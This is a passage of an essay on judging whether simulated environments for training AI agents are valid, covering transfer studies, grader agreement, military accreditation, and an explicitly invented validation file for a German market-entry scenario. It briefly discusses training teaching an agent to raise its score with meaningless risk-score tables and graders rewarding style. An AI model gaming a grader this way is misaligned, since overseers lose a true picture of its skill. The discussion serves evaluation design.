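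Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that simulated tests can rank models but can't estimate how far apart they are. Even the claim about ranking seems optimistic. The simulation correctly ranked one pair of models with a large gap between them, but developers more often have to choose between two nearly equal checkpoints.

### From one fictional shop to other tests

For Corecraft, the fictional seller of PC parts, transfer meant higher scores on tests that other researchers had written. Mehta and colleagues report gains on three of them after one round of training:

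| Test | What the agent does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel | Makes several software requests at once | 4.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Serves customers of another fictional shop | 7.4% |
| Tool Decathlon | Completes long tasks across 32 applications | 6.8% |

The gain on Tool Decathlon is the most persuasive because its tasks look least like customer support. The shop in τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench, is much closer to Corecraft. An agent that has learned to look up an order before answering, or to ask for the next page when a search returns exactly ten results, should do better in almost any simulated office.

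Mehta and colleagues say the gains are consistent with the quality of Corecraft's tasks, its expert rubrics and its realistic workflows. They may be right, but Surge AI makes the environment and benefits if people believe this explanation. Showing that realism caused the gains would require training the same model in a less realistic version of Corecraft and finding that it improved less on tasks outside the environment.

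### A simulated search engine that beat a live one

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the Qwen Team, tests whether training carries over to real software and the real web. The team trained a model to stand in for software by predicting what the software would return after each action. For example, given a command, the model writes the output that a computer terminal would show.

To train a search agent, the team had this model simulate a search engine in 1,000 invented worlds. Each world had a database of 300 to 500 rows of consistent but false facts, such as a ranking of smartphones on sale in 2029. The agent couldn't answer from memory, because the answers existed nowhere else, and it was unlikely to mistake the invented facts for real ones later. The team also told the simulated engine to hint at an answer in its search summaries without revealing it, so the agent had to open the pages.

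The team then tested the agent on WideSearch, in which an agent gathers facts from the real web into a table. The score combines the share of the agent's entries that are correct with the share of the correct entries that it found. A second copy of the same model trained with a live search engine. These are the scores from the first 60 training steps:

| Training | WideSearch score | Pages opened per attempt |
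|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | about 2.5 |
| Live search engine | 45.6 | about 1.5 |
| Simulated search engine | 50.3 | about 4.0 |

The last column helps explain the scores. Real search summaries often contain enough to answer a question, so the agent trained on them learned to open fewer pages. The simulated summaries never contained enough, so the other agent learned to open more pages, which helps when the task is to fill in a whole table. Training in the simulation worked better because it was deliberately harder than real search. A developer could probably get some of the same benefit by shortening a live search engine's summaries.

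Simulation without such instructions was much less useful. On Tool Decathlon, an agent's score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 after training in an ordinary simulation, but rose to 36.1 after training with planned errors, missing results and a fuller description of the hidden state. The choice of simulator also mattered. On QwenClawBench, a test of everyday digital work, the agent's score barely changed after training with a general-purpose model as the simulator (from 47.9 to 47.8), but rose to 55.0 with the purpose-built simulator.

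*Qwen-AgentWorld* also measured how closely its simulators matched real software. They did worst on search, where the best score was about 38 out of 100, largely because no model can reproduce the changing contents of the web. This hardly matters in an invented world, where the facts only have to be consistent. As in the psychiatric study, the simulator was good for training even though it matched reality poorly.

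Applying this to the German distributor would be risky. Opening another web page takes a search agent very little effort, so exaggerating the need for it does no great harm. But if the simulated distributor hides far more than real ones do, an agent trained with it may learn to treat every partner as a liar, and an honest distributor might walk away.

### Do more realistic users train better assistants?

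The study behind the User-Sim Index found that simulated customers are too cooperative. An obvious remedy is to train the simulator on real conversations. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, using about 130,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. Before each message, their simulated user also writes a private opinion of the assistant's last answer, with a rating from 1 to 5. For the training data, Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed these opinions from the conversations.

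The new simulator wrote more like real people than a model of the same size that was only instructed to act as a user. It scored 0.76, compared with 0.59 for the other model, on a measure of similarity in features such as vocabulary and sentence structure, where 1 is a perfect match.

Naous and colleagues then used different simulators to train copies of a small, old assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The reward was either the simulated user's own rating or a rating from a separate AI judge. They tested the assistants on 1,024 requests from WildBench, each with a checklist of 10 to 12 requirements:

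| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 28.8% |
| Instructions only | AI judge | 39.8% |
| Instructions only | Simulated user | 40.5% |
| Trained on conversations | AI judge | 40.6% |
| Trained, with private opinions | AI judge | 41.1% |
| Trained, with private opinions | Simulated user | 41.4% |

Training with any of these simulators added at least 11 points, and the more realistic ones added one or two points more. The standard deviations, up to about 1 point, come from sampling each assistant's answers three times, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training. The clearer advantage is that using the simulated user's own rating cut computation by more than half.

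The test was a poor way to detect the benefits of realism, so this result doesn't show that realism is unimportant. An AI judge scored one response to each request, and no user, real or simulated, replied. Realistic users should mainly teach an assistant to cope with vague answers, changes of mind and irritation, and a test without a conversation can't measure most of that. A better test would have people use the trained assistants to solve their own problems.

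### Why these results say little about strategy

The four studies tested different things under the name of transfer:

| Study | What the agent faced in the test | How the test scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidgall and colleagues | Psychiatrists acting as patients | Psychiatrists with an answer key |
| Mehta and colleagues | Other simulated offices and software | Mostly automatic checks |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | The real web and real software | Mostly reference answers and scripts |
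| Naous and colleagues | Written requests | An AI judge with checklists |

Most of these tasks have checkable answers, so an agent could do well on all of them and still advise Cirrus Sleep to buy the wrong German company.

Psychiatry is closer to strategy because the agent has to draw information out of people and act on incomplete evidence. But the graders had an answer key with the diagnosis and recommended treatment, and no such key exists for the German decision. Treatment planning is the part of the study most like strategy, since several plans may be defensible, and the psychiatrists found the smallest gain there.

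### What a strategy test would look like

In a transfer test for strategy, an outside group would wait until training ends and then recruit real companies that are considering a new market, a takeover or the closure of a product line. Some of the decisions should be unlike anything in the training environment. All of them should be current and the files private, so that the outcomes can't be in the model's training data.

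The trained agent and the original model would get the same files and the same prompt, and each would question the firm's own finance director and sales staff. These people answer better the second time, so the order in which the two agents question them should be random. The researchers should also record how much of the staff's time each agent takes. A strategy agent that behaved like the psychiatric one might send the finance director 60 messages, which would be a serious defect however good its final report was.

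At least three strategists would then compare the two recommendations for each firm. They should see the firm's files but not the environment's rubric, as in the comparisons during training. They should also guess which recommendation came from the trained agent. If they usually guess correctly, they may be rewarding a recognisable style.

Further comparisons would show where any improvement came from:

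| Compare the trained agent with | To find out |
|---|---|
| The same model before training | Whether training helped |
| A copy trained on the rubric without a simulation | Whether the simulation added anything |
| A copy trained with a distributor who accepts every offer | Whether realistic bargaining mattered |
| An experienced strategist with the same files | How good the agent is by human standards |

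The number of firms needed depends on the size of the improvement. If strategists truly prefer the trained agent's advice 70% of the time, 60 pairs give a little over an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If they prefer it 65% of the time, a similar chance requires about 90 pairs. A test of this size is expensive, but the psychiatric study was able to include 60 pairs.

Ratings alone would show only that the agent writes what strategists like. Both agents should also state probabilities for events the firm can later observe, such as whether a distributor places a second order within a year. Researchers can then score these forecasts. The firm will pursue only one option, so each agent should make many forecasts about every option.

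The most direct test is to randomly give firms advice from either the trained agent or the original model, then compare their profits years later. An 80% chance of detecting a gain of *d* standard deviations in profit requires about 16/*d*² firms in each group. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations would be impressive for a single piece of advice, and detecting it would require about 400 firms in each group. A developer with only ten client firms should rely on the blind ratings and the scored forecasts, and treat the firms' profits as anecdotal evidence.

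## Deciding whether the environment is good enough to use

After testing, the developer of the German scenario has many mixed findings. Strategists agree about some parts of the job and disagree about others, the grader is fairly consistent, and the trained agent has impressed a few real companies. Someone now has to decide whether to use the environment, and the number of findings doesn't show whether something important is missing.

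### Starting from the intended use

Kane (1990) complained in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* that the literature on testing explained how to collect each kind of evidence but gave little help in choosing between them, so people tended to collect whatever was convenient. A developer who measures grader agreement to three decimal places but has never spoken to a German distributor has a similar problem, because agreement between graders doesn't show whether the environment is realistic.

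Kane's remedy is to write out the reasoning that leads from a score to the planned decision, then look for evidence on the steps that seem most doubtful. Cook and Hatala describe the four steps that he usually gives. For the German scenario, they might be:

1. **Scoring:** the grader's 0.7 reflects how well the agent did in that attempt.
2. **Generalisation:** the agent would get a similar average on other scenarios of the same kind.
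3. **Extrapolation:** agents that score well here also give real companies good advice.
4. **Decision:** the score is a reasonable basis for what the developer plans to do.

Kane was writing about tests for people. Training an AI agent requires a further claim, that raising the score also raises the skill. This claim can fail even when the first three hold for an untrained agent. For example, training might teach the agent to raise its score by adding tables of meaningless risk scores.

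*The interpretation-use argument* (Raymond, Dai and McAllister, 2024) sets out each step and the conditions under which it might fail. Extrapolation would fail, for instance, if real distributors walked away from an agent that the simulated distributor tolerates. Writing these conditions down gives the developer something specific to test. Raymond et al. also point out that Kane meant his four steps as examples, though researchers often copy them without asking whether they fit.

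The claim that most needs testing depends on how the environment will be used. Cook and Hatala imagine a teacher who wants to use a checklist to score trainee doctors as they practise a lumbar puncture (drawing fluid from the lower spine) on a model. Earlier studies of the checklist found that raters agreed and that scores rose after training, but nobody had directly compared performance on the model with performance on patients. Cook and Hatala accept this evidence for deciding whether a first-year doctor may try the procedure on a patient under supervision, but not for certifying neurologists to do it alone. The first decision can rest on weaker evidence because a supervisor can step in if the score was wrong.

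### Someone has to sign

The US military makes this judgement formally, through accreditation. Goerger quotes the official definition of accreditation as certification that a model or simulation is acceptable "for use for a specific purpose". A validator reports how well the simulation matches the real thing, and an accrediting authority decides whether the match is good enough for that purpose. The current policy is a US Department of Defense instruction that took effect in September 2024 (DoD, 2024). Guidance from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, applies accreditation to each simulation and each intended use, so approving a simulation for training pilots would not cover using it to test a missile.

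The validator is not always independent. According to Goerger, the model's sponsor normally validates it. The DOT&E guidance is stricter about simulated enemy weapons. For the programmes that DOT&E oversees, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether those weapons are realistic. The developer of the German scenario could likewise have someone outside the company who has worked in German retail make the final decision on whether the simulated distributor is realistic.

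A signature can also be a formality. A US Army pamphlet describes face validation as a starting point for more thorough work. Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute, which studies combat using historical data, writes that this work very rarely follows, and asks whether the aim is often just to "sprinkle holy water" on the model. He is drawing on experience, not a count of cases, but he has worked on more validations than most people in the field.

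Someone who will be accountable for bad results, such as the head of the team that will advise clients, should sign the approval. Whoever bought the environment has too much reason to approve it. The signed statement should name the evidence, the permitted use and the uses it does not cover.

### Can one number make the decision?

Caban's shortcut is to multiply V₁, V₂ and V₃, the shares of validity that survive in the tasks, the simulation and the grading. The product is the maximum overall validity, which was 0.42 in the earlier example. He would want independent validation before any important decision if the result is 0.50 or less, and a redesign if it is 0.30 or less. At 0.42, the developer could keep using the environment but should not rely on its scores for important decisions without independent validation.

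This heuristic multiplies factors that measure different things. V₁ is the overlap between the actual tasks and an ideal set of tasks, which nobody can observe. V₂ is an intraclass correlation between agents' success with simulated and real people, and V₃ is an agreement statistic for the grading. A value of 0.8 means something different in each case, so it is unclear what the product measures.

The inputs can also come from the wrong set of tasks. For the retail tasks in τ-bench, Caban lists a V₁ of 0.62 and a V₂ of 0.88, which multiply to 0.55. But the 0.62 comes from the do-nothing agent's 38% pass rate on the airline tasks. The same fault affected only 6% of the retail tasks, which would make V₁ 0.94 and the product 0.83. Caban states the source, but a reader who saw only the table would think the retail test much worse than the evidence suggests.

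The formula also assumes that the losses are unrelated. This matters, for example, when validity means the correlation between an agent's score and its real skill, skill has a variance of 1, and the simulation and the grader each add errors with a variance of 1.

| The two kinds of error | Skill and simulated performance | Simulated performance and score | Product | Actual correlation of score with skill |
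|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Tend to add up (correlation 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Tend to cancel (correlation −0.5) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The errors add up if the simulated distributor gives talkative agents better deals and the grader also scores long transcripts higher. Caban expects shared biases like this when one company's models write the tasks, play the people and do the grading, and he warns that the formula is then too optimistic. If the grader instead marks talkative agents down, it offsets part of the distributor's error, and the score is more valid than the product, which is therefore not a true upper limit, at least on this reading of validity.

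Multiplying the three figures hides which part is weak, even if each figure is correct. Three mediocre parts (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and two perfect parts with a poor grader (1 × 1 × 0.42) both come to 0.42, but they need different repairs. The developer should report the three figures instead of their product.

### An invented file for the German scenario

Suppose the validator hands over the following results. All of them are invented.

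| Test | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Eight strategists rate 60 recommendations | Krippendorff's alpha is 0.74 for how well the agent questioned the evidence, but 0.36 for its choice of strategy |
| The grader scores the same attempts twice | The order of two attempts changes in 12% of pairs |
| Strategists and the grader pick the better of two attempts | The grader agrees with a strategist 74% of the time, and two strategists agree 76% of the time |
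| Twenty strategists play the scenario | Their scores correlate at 0.40 with their forecasting records (95% interval −0.05 to 0.72) |
| Former distributors replace the simulated one | Model A's average falls from 0.68 to 0.57, and Model B's from 0.66 to 0.62 |
| The trained agent and the original model advise 12 real companies | Strategists prefer the trained agent's advice in 9 cases, but find a serious error in 2 of its 12 recommendations |

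This is enough to approve training with expert checks. The grader ranks attempts about as well as a strategist does, which is good enough for GRPO. The exception is the choice of strategy, which the developer should leave out of the reward because strategists hardly agree about it. The result from the 12 companies is encouraging, although luck alone would produce nine or more wins about 7% of the time. If the approval is a mistake, strategists who compare checkpoints during training should notice the model getting worse. The developer would then go back to an earlier checkpoint and lose some computing time and strategists' hours.

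The same file does not justify ranking models. Model A beats Model B in the simulation but loses to it with human distributors. That reversal may be due to chance, but the rest of the file doesn't support the ranking either. The strategists' scores might be unrelated to their records, and in the psychiatric study, a simulator that trained an agent well still greatly overestimated the agent's gains. A company choosing between the two models should pay for more sessions with human distributors.

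Letting the agent advise companies on its own would be reckless. It made two serious errors in 12 recommendations, so its true rate of serious errors could plausibly be from 5% to 45%. Even if it had made none with 12 companies, the rate could still have been as high as 22%. To show that the rate is below 2%, the developer would need to test the agent with about 150 companies and find no serious errors.

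Having a strategist check every recommendation before the client sees it would be a more sensible use, but it assumes that strategists catch the agent's errors, which nobody has tested. They caught two, and the file doesn't show how many they missed. The developer could test this by planting errors in some recommendations and counting how many the strategists find.

The signed decision could be quite short:

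> The environment is accepted for training market-entry agents for six months, provided that the reward excludes the choice of strategy and strategists compare checkpoints four times in each run. It is not accepted for comparing models or for advising companies, even with review.

### When the agent does better than the experts

Most of the file uses strategists' opinions as the standard. This is reasonable while the agent is less skilled than the strategists, but AI has already overtaken experts in some kinds of work.

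Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data. The model being tested designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI model wrote the code and ran them, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Twenty-four human researchers worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem and up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. The best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. The main measure was

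compute multiplier = computing time the best expert needed to reach a score / computing time the model needed

If the expert needed 40 hours and the model 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone made almost no difference. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their pay.

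Jaffe and Sherburn could detect this because they scored results on data that neither the researchers nor the models had seen. They did not score whether the models worked like experts, and in some ways the models didn't. The strongest humans first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. The human habit is better practice, and a rubric should include it. But a grader that rewarded models for matching the experts in every respect would also penalise whatever made Opus 5.5 faster than the experts.

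Anthropic chose the other standard for TASTE, a test of judgement about AI safety research. For each of its 92 pairs of research proposals, the correct answer is the one experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that researchers agree with these answers 77% of the time. A model that scores higher than that predicts researchers' preferences very well, but the test doesn't measure whether the proposals it picks would lead to better research.

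Training on likeness can even make a good agent worse. Suppose strategists choose correctly between two options 70% of the time, an agent does so 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The agent agrees with a strategist in

0.85 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 64% of cases

An agent that copied the strategist would always agree with them but be right only 70% of the time. Rewarding agreement would therefore train a more accurate agent to copy the strategist.

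Later outcomes are the obvious replacement. They worked well in *TasteVal* because a program could usually score the chosen problems in under ten minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be chance, since there were only four problems, and the experts had been able to see their scores. Still, the version with hidden scoring is closer to strategists' work, because they never get a score every ten minutes.

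In strategy work, the developer could have strategists forecast the same events at real companies that the agent forecasts in the transfer test. The developer only needs to track the events on which the agent and the strategists made opposite predictions, because the others can't show who is better. If there are 30 such events and the agent is right about 20, an agent no better than the strategists would do that well only about 5% of the time. The main drawback is that the developer will probably have replaced the agent before the results arrive.

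Another replacement is to give the experts more time or help. A strategist who would never have noticed a damaging clause in the distributor's contract can confirm it in minutes once it is pointed out, but checking a whole recommendation takes much longer. If three strategists each spent two days on each of 60 pairs, the work would take 2,880 hours and cost about $343,000 at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn allowed for their researchers. An AI assistant could reduce the hours, but if it is related to the agent, it may overlook the same errors and wrongly reassure the strategists. The developer can test the help by planting errors, although people can plant only errors they already understand.

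None of this changes the rules against bribery or invented market research. An agent that outperforms every strategist still has to obey them.

### When to validate again

Cook and Hatala write that, strictly speaking, evidence applies only to the purpose, setting and group of people it was collected for. In practice, the developer has to decide which tests to repeat after each change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
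|---|---|
| A new model trains in the environment | Grader against strategists on the new model's work, reading of logs, transfer |
| A new or updated grader | Repeat scoring, comparison with strategists |
| A new model plays the distributor | Comparison with human distributors |
| The German market changes | The affected assumptions, then any case whose best answer depends on them |
| Someone proposes a new use | The whole argument, although much of the evidence may still apply |

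A new model needs the most attention because it may find tricks the old one never tried. Models are also changing quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' compute multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a six-month-old file describes an agent a quarter as efficient at research as the current one. Strategy skills may improve more slowly, but a developer shouldn't assume so.

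When replacing a grader, the developer can have the old and new graders score the same 200 saved attempts. In the invented file, the old grader ordered 12% of pairs differently when it scored them a second time. If the new grader disagrees with the old one on many more pairs than that, it is in effect a new reward, and strategists should test it before training continues. A company that rents its grader from another AI company should rescore the 200 attempts regularly, in case the model changes without notice.

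The environment needs updating when a change in the world alters the best decision. In the earlier profit example, using a distributor was best if the chance of strong demand was between 25% and 58%. If new sales figures raise the estimate from 50% to 55%, the environment can stay as it is. At 60%, buying a German brand becomes the better choice, and simulated profits still based on 50% will train the agent to give outdated advice. The developer should record these thresholds next to the assumptions and check new estimates against them whenever new figures come out.

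A new use needs a new decision, even if the software is the same. If the sales team wants to print the agent's training scores in a brochure, it should need a separate approval, and the evidence in the invented file isn't strong enough to grant it.
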